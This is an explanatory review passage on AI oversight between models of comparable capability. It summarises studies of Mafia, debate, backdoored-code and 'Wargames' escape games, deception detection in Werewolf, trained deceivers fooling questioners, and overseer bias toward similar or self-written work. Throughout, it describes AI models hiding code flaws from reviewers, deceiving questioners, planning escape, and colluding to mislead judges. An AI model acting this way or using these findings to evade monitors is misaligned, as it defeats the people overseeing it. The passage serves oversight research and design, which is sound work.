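The researchers measured general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They acknowledge that these ratings partly reflect style. They expected a model's rating in a game to depend on its general rating g in three stages. Below some level g₁, the model is too weak to play properly, so its game rating is flat. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, the game rating rises linearly with g. Above g₂, the model already plays as well as possible, so the game rating is flat again.

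The first test used a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the total to 1, 6, 11 and 16 always wins, because whatever the other player adds, the next number in the series is within reach. Language models wrote programs to play the game. Greater capability couldn't help a model once it had found the winning series, and the programs' ratings roughly followed the three stages.

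On the sloping part, each role has its own line:

overseer's rating = a_G + m_G × g

opponent's rating = a_H + m_H × g.

If the two models are equally capable, g is the same in both lines, and the overseer's lead is

(a_G − a_H) + (m_G − m_H) × g.

The intercepts a_G and a_H reflect how hard the game is for each side, and the slopes show how much each side gains from general capability. Suppose the overseer's slope is 1, the opponent's is 0.5, and two equally capable models start with even odds. If both improve by 200 general points, the overseer gains 200 rating points and the opponent gains 100, so the overseer wins 64% of the time. If the slopes were swapped, it would win 36% of the time.

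Unlike the capability-gap curve for jailbreaks, separate slopes allow general progress to favour one side.

### Four games

The games differ in which side gains from general capability, and the slopes don't all point the same way.

| Game | Overseer | Opponent | Effect of capability on the overseer's rating | Effect on the opponent's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers | One hidden mafia member | Rises faster | Rises |
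| Debate | Judge | Two debaters | Rises | Flat |
| Backdoor Code | Code reviewer | Programmer | Nearly flat | Rises steeply |
| Wargames | Monitor | AI trying to escape | Rises | Mostly flat |

In Mafia, the mafia member secretly removes one villager each night, and by day everyone talks and votes to expel a suspect. Engels and colleagues found that more capable models were better at both hiding as the mafia member and detecting the mafia member as villagers, but detection improved more. If both sides use equally capable models, the villagers should therefore do better as those models improve. The study tested only one mix of players, and adding a second mafia member who could back up the first one's story might change how much each side improves with capability.

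In the debate game, two debaters argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge who can't look up the answer picks a winner. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges were right more often, and more capable debaters didn't make the judge's task harder. Two other question sets gave similar results, but on a fourth, BoolQ, the capability of the judge and the debaters made little difference.

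The debaters' flat line is a result of the game's design as much as of the models. The same model argues for both the right answer and the wrong one, so both cases improve as it becomes more persuasive. Debate is meant to work this way as an oversight method, and it did in this game. But a persuasive model arguing unopposed for the wrong answer could still do better as it improves. The researchers also point out that two advanced debaters might cooperate to mislead the judge.

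The code game looks worst for overseers. The opponent adds a hidden flaw to a correct program. It wins if the altered program still passes its ordinary tests but gives a wrong answer on an input the opponent chose, and the overseer fails to flag it. The overseer starts with a large advantage, and even the strongest opponents had trouble getting much above a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers. But the opponent's performance rises much faster with capability, so the overseer's advantage shrinks as both sides improve.

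Engels and colleagues looked into why, and found that better models mostly just produced more altered programs that worked. When they counted only working ones, better models were no more likely to get a flaw past the overseer. The opponent's chance of winning is

chance that the altered program works × chance that the overseer misses a working one,

and only the first part rose. Suppose the overseer misses 30% of working flaws, whoever wrote them. An opponent whose programs work 40% of the time wins 12% of games, and one whose programs always work wins 30%. After that, being better at programming gains it nothing. The steep line should therefore flatten out once models can reliably write working code, which the best models now do on problems like these. It may steepen again if later models learn to hide flaws better. The flaws in this game were also simpler than real ones, and often obvious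 to a human, so the game says little about skilled concealment in a large program.

In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and another plays the company's monitor. Each submits five actions for every simulated month. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates what happens and decides after five months whether the AI got out. More capable models did better as monitors, but mostly not as escapees. This could be because monitoring benefits more from intelligence, or because the narrator, which was the same model in every game, didn't recognise cleverer escape plans. The narrator also reused material, including a fictional scientist who appeared in 12% of the games. When it scored the escapees on eight broad strategies, models of different strength had similar profiles.

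Three of the four slopes favour the overseer, and the exception probably has a ceiling. This is mildly encouraging for oversight between equals, but it is far from proof, because the researchers ran most of the games between February and April 2025 and the strongest player was a version of GPT-4o. Each opponent was also following an instruction to deceive. A model that had learned deception through training might be much better at it, as the trained jailbreak attackers were.

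### When the opponent is 400 points ahead

Developers may sometimes have no trusted overseer as capable as the model they want to check. In one proposal, which Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it becomes the trusted overseer for the next. They used the fitted lines to estimate how often the whole chain would succeed in each game if the final model were 400 general points above the first overseer and the chain used the best number of steps for that game.

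| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's figure is the highest but not very impressive, since a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In the other games, a random player almost never wins. Wargames has the lowest figure even though its slopes favour the overseer, because the slopes show how results change when both sides improve, and here the opponent is more capable than the overseer.

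These figures also give a lower bound on the overseer's chances in a contest between equals. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so the last step must succeed at least as often as the whole chain. The overseer at that step is weaker than the model it checks. An overseer equal to that model would do at least as well, provided that its rating doesn't fall as capability rises. So an equal overseer should win at least 13.5% of the time in Mafia and 9.4% in Wargames, at that level of capability. The real figures could be much higher, and the bound is mainly useful as a reminder of how different overseeing an equal is from overseeing a stronger model through a chain.

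The estimates depend on a long extrapolation. According to the study's first version, the 14 models had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so no two were 400 points apart. The estimates also assume that the lines continue straight.

Adding steps helps only if the overseer already has an advantage against an equal. Suppose that both slopes are 1 and call the overseer's lead at equal capability L. A chain of n steps across a gap of Δ general points succeeds with probability

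(1 + 10^((Δ/n − L)/400))^(−n).

This table applies the formula to a gap of 400 points.

| Overseer's lead over an equal opponent | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 400 points | 50% | 58% |
| None | 9% | 6% |

In the first row, halving the gap makes each step so much easier that two steps are more likely to succeed than one. In the second, the overseer would have only even odds against an equal, so oversight would fail about half the time at each step, even in a very long chain of tiny steps. The balance at equal capability therefore matters even to developers who never plan to use equal overseers, because it determines whether they can work up from weaker overseers in small steps.

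The calculation treats the steps as independent. In practice, a model that evaded its overseer at one step would become the overseer at the next, and it might put little effort into the job.

### Spotting liars in Werewolf and Mafia

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at whether language models can tell when another player is lying, using 100 games of Werewolf, a close relative of Mafia. Each game had eight players: two Werewolves, four Villagers, a Seer who could check one player's role each night, and a Doctor who could protect one. After every public statement, the speaker privately recorded whether the statement was deceptive, and the other players recorded whether they thought it was.

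The Werewolves won 70 games, the Villagers won 10, and the other 20 had no winner. This result mostly reflects rules that favour the Werewolves. If the group expelled someone at random every day and the Doctor never saved anyone, the Villagers would still win only about 23% of games. The actual Villagers won 12.5% of the games that had a winner, so discussion doesn't seem to have helped them. The researchers suspect that deception improves faster than lie detection, but the 70 wins alone don't show that models lie much better than they detect lies.

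The lie-detection results support the same conclusion. Players' judgements matched the speaker's own record 52% of the time. When a player called a statement deceptive, the speaker had also marked it as deceptive 71% to 73% of the time. This is only slightly better than picking statements at random, because speakers had marked 69.4% of all statements as deceptive.

The speakers' records are a poor guide to which statements were lies, though. Villagers, who had little reason to lie, marked 107 of their 150 statements as deceptive, apparently because they counted caution and omission as deception. The paper's figures for Werewolves also conflict, since its summary gives 31% of turns as deceptive and its results give 56 of 74 statements (76%). The experiment is better evidence of whom the players distrusted than of how many lies they caught.

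Players in the Werewolf games suspected the Doctor and the Seer, who were on the group's side, more than the Werewolves. Average suspicion was 60.8% for the Doctor, 55.1% for the Seer and 53.3% for the Werewolves. Doctors and Seers keep secrets for the group's sake, and other players mistook this for guilt. Suspicion of the Seer fell from 57.2% to 48.5% after it shared what it knew. An overseer at a shop could make the same mistake with an agent that won't tell customers how the fraud checks work.

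*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) used GPT-4 Turbo as an outside observer of Mafia games. GPT-4o played as all ten players, two of them mafia, in each of 35 games. GPT-4 Turbo then read the transcripts, with the players' true roles removed, and tried to name both mafia members. It did the same for 28 games between humans.

| Transcripts | Found at least one | Expected by chance | Found both | Expected by chance |
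|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI players | 52.27% | 37.77% | 8.09% | 2.20% |
| Human players | 58.62% | 40.29% | 12.64% | 2.64% |

The observer did better than chance on both the human and AI games, but slightly worse on the AI games. Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people do, but the evidence is weak. With 111 partial transcripts from one group and 87 from the other, a gap of six percentage points could easily be luck, and two of those points arise because the observer had slightly fewer players to choose from in the human games.

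The observer gained little from the extra text in AI games. These games averaged about 29,500 words, compared with about 430 for human games. People gave themselves away in a few short remarks, but the AI players were no easier to catch despite writing nearly 70 times as much. The observer, GPT-4 Turbo, is an older relative of GPT-4o and not its equal, so an observer as capable as GPT-4o might have done better.

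*Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether one model can tell if another is lying, in a setting that reverses the usual roles. An attacker model tries to find out a private fact, such as which team an employee belongs to. A defender model knows the fact and tries to satisfy the attacker with a false answer. The attacker is therefore in an overseer's position, because it has to decide whether the defender is telling the truth.

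The deceiver was always Qwen3-14B, a small model instructed to work out what the questioner believed. Four questioners received the same instructions.

| Questioner | How often Qwen3-14B fooled it |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 38.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.7% |

The stronger questioners were no harder to fool, and GPT-5.4 was the easiest. With about 150 conversations for each, the small differences could be chance, but the gap between the first row and the last probably isn't. Greater general capability doesn't seem to improve detection by itself, at least among models that are all fairly capable. This differs from the results for Mafia and debate, where the overseer lines rise. One possible reason is that the instructions told every questioner how to raise and lower its trust, which may have left stronger models little room to use better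 judgement.

Xiao and colleagues argue that the questioner's tactics matter more than its underlying model, which is true against a strong deceiver. Gemini 3 Pro's success rate as a deceiver fell from 57.8% to 28.0% when the questioner was told to expect deception and to pretend to know more than it did. But against Qwen with the same basic prompt, changing the questioner's tactics moved the success rate only between 34.0% and 39.3%, less than changing the questioner's model did. Organizations therefore can't assume that instructing an overseer to be more suspicious will make it so.

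Training the deceiver made a larger difference. When the questioner already knew something relevant, training raised Qwen's success rate from 13.2% to 42.4%, above the 34.4% that the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro reached without training. The questioners received no training, so the experiment can't show which side would gain more from equal training.

### Overseers that make the same mistakes

All of these games have an opponent, but an agent can also cause harm through an honest mistake. Oversight then depends on whether the overseer makes the same mistake. Two copies of a model learned from the same text and have the same gaps, so if the agent misreads a refund rule, its copy probably will too.

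Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Simply counting how often two models agree is misleading, because two very accurate models agree on most questions by both being right. The researchers' measure removes this effect:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose two models each get 90% of a set of four-option questions right. By chance, they would both be right on 81% of the questions and occasionally pick the same wrong option, so they would agree on about 81.3%. If they actually agree on 94%, the similarity is (0.94 − 0.813)/0.187, or about 0.68, on a scale where 0 means unrelated mistakes and 1 means identical answers. The full measure uses the probability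 that each model gives to every option, so it also captures near-misses.

Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for the judged models' accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, even across developers, so using an overseer from another company is only a partial remedy. This fits Yang's finding that checkers from different companies added little. Goel and colleagues also found that a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels gained more when the two knew different things.

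A hypothetical example shows how similarity between an agent and its overseer weakens oversight. The agent handles 100 cases and gets 10 wrong. The overseer works through each case itself and objects when its answer differs from the agent's.

| Overseer | Errors caught, out of 10 | Correct decisions disputed, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| A copy that repeats 7 of the 10 mistakes | 3 | 3 |
| An equally capable model with unrelated mistakes | 9 | 9 |
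| A weaker model, right 80% of the time, with unrelated mistakes | 8 | 18 |

An overseer that is a copy of the model it checks rarely objects, and half of its objections are correct, but it misses most errors. A weaker model catches nearly as many errors as a model of equal capability that isn't a copy, but it causes twice as many needless disputes, each of which someone has to settle. The best overseer matches the model it checks in capability but differs from it in other ways, and this kind will be the hardest to find if capable models keep growing more alike.

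The example understates a little how well a copy can check work, because it assumes that checking means doing the work again, when it's often easier than that. A model that failed to look up the delivery date may detect the omission at once when asked whether anyone looked it up. This kind of review may catch oversights, though it won't catch errors caused by gaps in knowledge that both copies share.

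A copy of a strong agent can follow everything the agent has done, while a weaker overseer may be unable to, even if its mistakes are independent of the agent's. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the target model was the best critic of its own refusals, but it had the advantage of its own session's records. A different model with the same records might have done as well. If so, an operator could get most of the benefit of a copy without the gaps a copy shares with the agent.

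### Going easy on its own work

A copy might also recognise an error and still judge it too kindly. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models comparing summaries of news articles tended to prefer their own, even where human readers saw no difference in quality. The models also identified their own writing more often than chance. As the researchers trained models to recognise their own text better, the preference for it also grew.

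A model may prefer its own answer because the answer is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated this from bias in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* by using mathematics, factual and programming questions with checkable answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, and were mostly right to. But when a model's own answer was wrong, it often still preferred that answer, and stronger models did this more than weaker ones. Letting the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced the problem.

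A stronger model makes fewer errors, so an overseer is usually right to approve its work, but the overseer is there to catch the rare errors that remain. If an organization measures only how often the overseer's verdicts are correct, that figure could rise with each upgrade even as the overseer becomes more likely to approve the remaining errors.

How an action is presented to an overseer also affects how strictly the overseer judges it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models were more likely to let a risky or faulty action pass when it appeared earlier in the conversation as something they had just done than when the same action appeared in a new conversation as material to review. Telling a model that it had written the action didn't have this effect by itself, so the cause seems to be the continuing conversation.

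Anyone with only one model can still use it to oversee itself. The worst way is to ask the agent at the end of its own conversation, for example, "was that refund correct?" A fresh session of the same model, given the order records and the proposed payment but not the conversation that led to it, costs little more and is less biased toward approving the payment. It will still share the agent's gaps in knowledge. A developer that tests an overseer on other models' errors may also overestimate how well it will catch its own errors.

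### Choosing the task, the information, the overseers and the budget

Engels and colleagues recommend choosing oversight tasks in which the overseer starts ahead and gains more from extra capability than its opponent does. Developers often have some choice of task. The shop could ask its overseer whether a refund conversation seems honest, but this is close to the Werewolf players' task, and the overseer may do about as well as they did. Or the shop could require the agent to state the delivery date, the condition of the goods and the policy clause that applies, and ask the overseer to check each against the records, since a false date is no harder to find when a more capable model wrote it. For judgements that no record can settle, the shop could have one copy of the model argue for the refund and another against it, so that a gain in persuasiveness helps both sides.

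In the deception experiments, information mattered more than capability. In Xiao and colleagues' main test, Gemini 3 Pro fooled the questioner 57.8% of the time overall but only 34.4% of the time when the questioner knew a relevant fact, so it must have succeeded nearly every time the questioner didn't know one. In an early version of the task, where the questioner had no list of possible answers and so couldn't rule anything out, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded every time.

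The questioner's knowledge protected it only while the deceiver had to guess what the questioner knew. When the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro that information, its success rate at deceiving the questioner rose from 58.7% to 99.3%. So the shop's overseer should have its own access to the courier's records, and the agent it checks shouldn't be able to tell which records it will look at. An overseer loses most of its advantage if it starts by explaining what it has already confirmed.

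Time also helps, though more slowly. GPT-4 Turbo found at least one mafia member in 31% of the AI games after the first day, which is no better than guessing, and in 69% after the third. In Werewolf, average suspicion of the Werewolves rose from 52% to just over 60% during a game, while suspicion of ordinary Villagers stayed around 45%. An overseer that sees an agent's whole history of refunds should do better than one that sees each refund alone. If payments can wait until the end of the day, the overseer will have more evidence when it reviews them.

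A developer choosing an overseer can measure how much the candidates' missed errors overlap with those of the current overseer, instead of assuming that models from different brands make different mistakes. The developer could collect a few hundred errors that its agent has made and test which ones each candidate catches. A candidate that catches 60% of all the errors but few of those the current overseer misses adds little. If the agent may be hostile, the test also needs errors deliberately designed to escape notice, because accidental errors alone will make every overseer look better than it is.

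The last choice is how much to spend, and an overseer doesn't have to match the agent's budget on every action. Let q be the chance that an action is bad, d the chance that the overseer catches a bad one, and L the loss if nobody does. Let c be the cost of a check, f the chance of a false alarm on a good action, and B the cost of dealing with one. A check pays for itself if

q × d × L > c + (1 − q) × f × B.

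Suppose one approved refund in 1,000 is wrong, the overseer catches 90% of the wrong ones, each check costs two cents, and 1% of good refunds trigger a false alarm that costs $5 in staff time. Checking a refund then costs about seven cents on average, mostly because of false alarms. The check prevents an average loss of about 16 cents on a $180 refund and under two cents on a $20 refund, so it is worthwhile only for refunds above about $78. A better overseer could lower that threshold, but halving the false alarms would lower it more than eliminating the two-cent charge for each check.

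This works if bad refunds are accidents. If the agent or its customers might be dishonest, a fixed threshold of $78 is likely to lead to many refunds of $77, and q will no longer be one in 1,000 just below the threshold. The shop would then do better to also check a random sample of smaller refunds, without telling the agent which ones.
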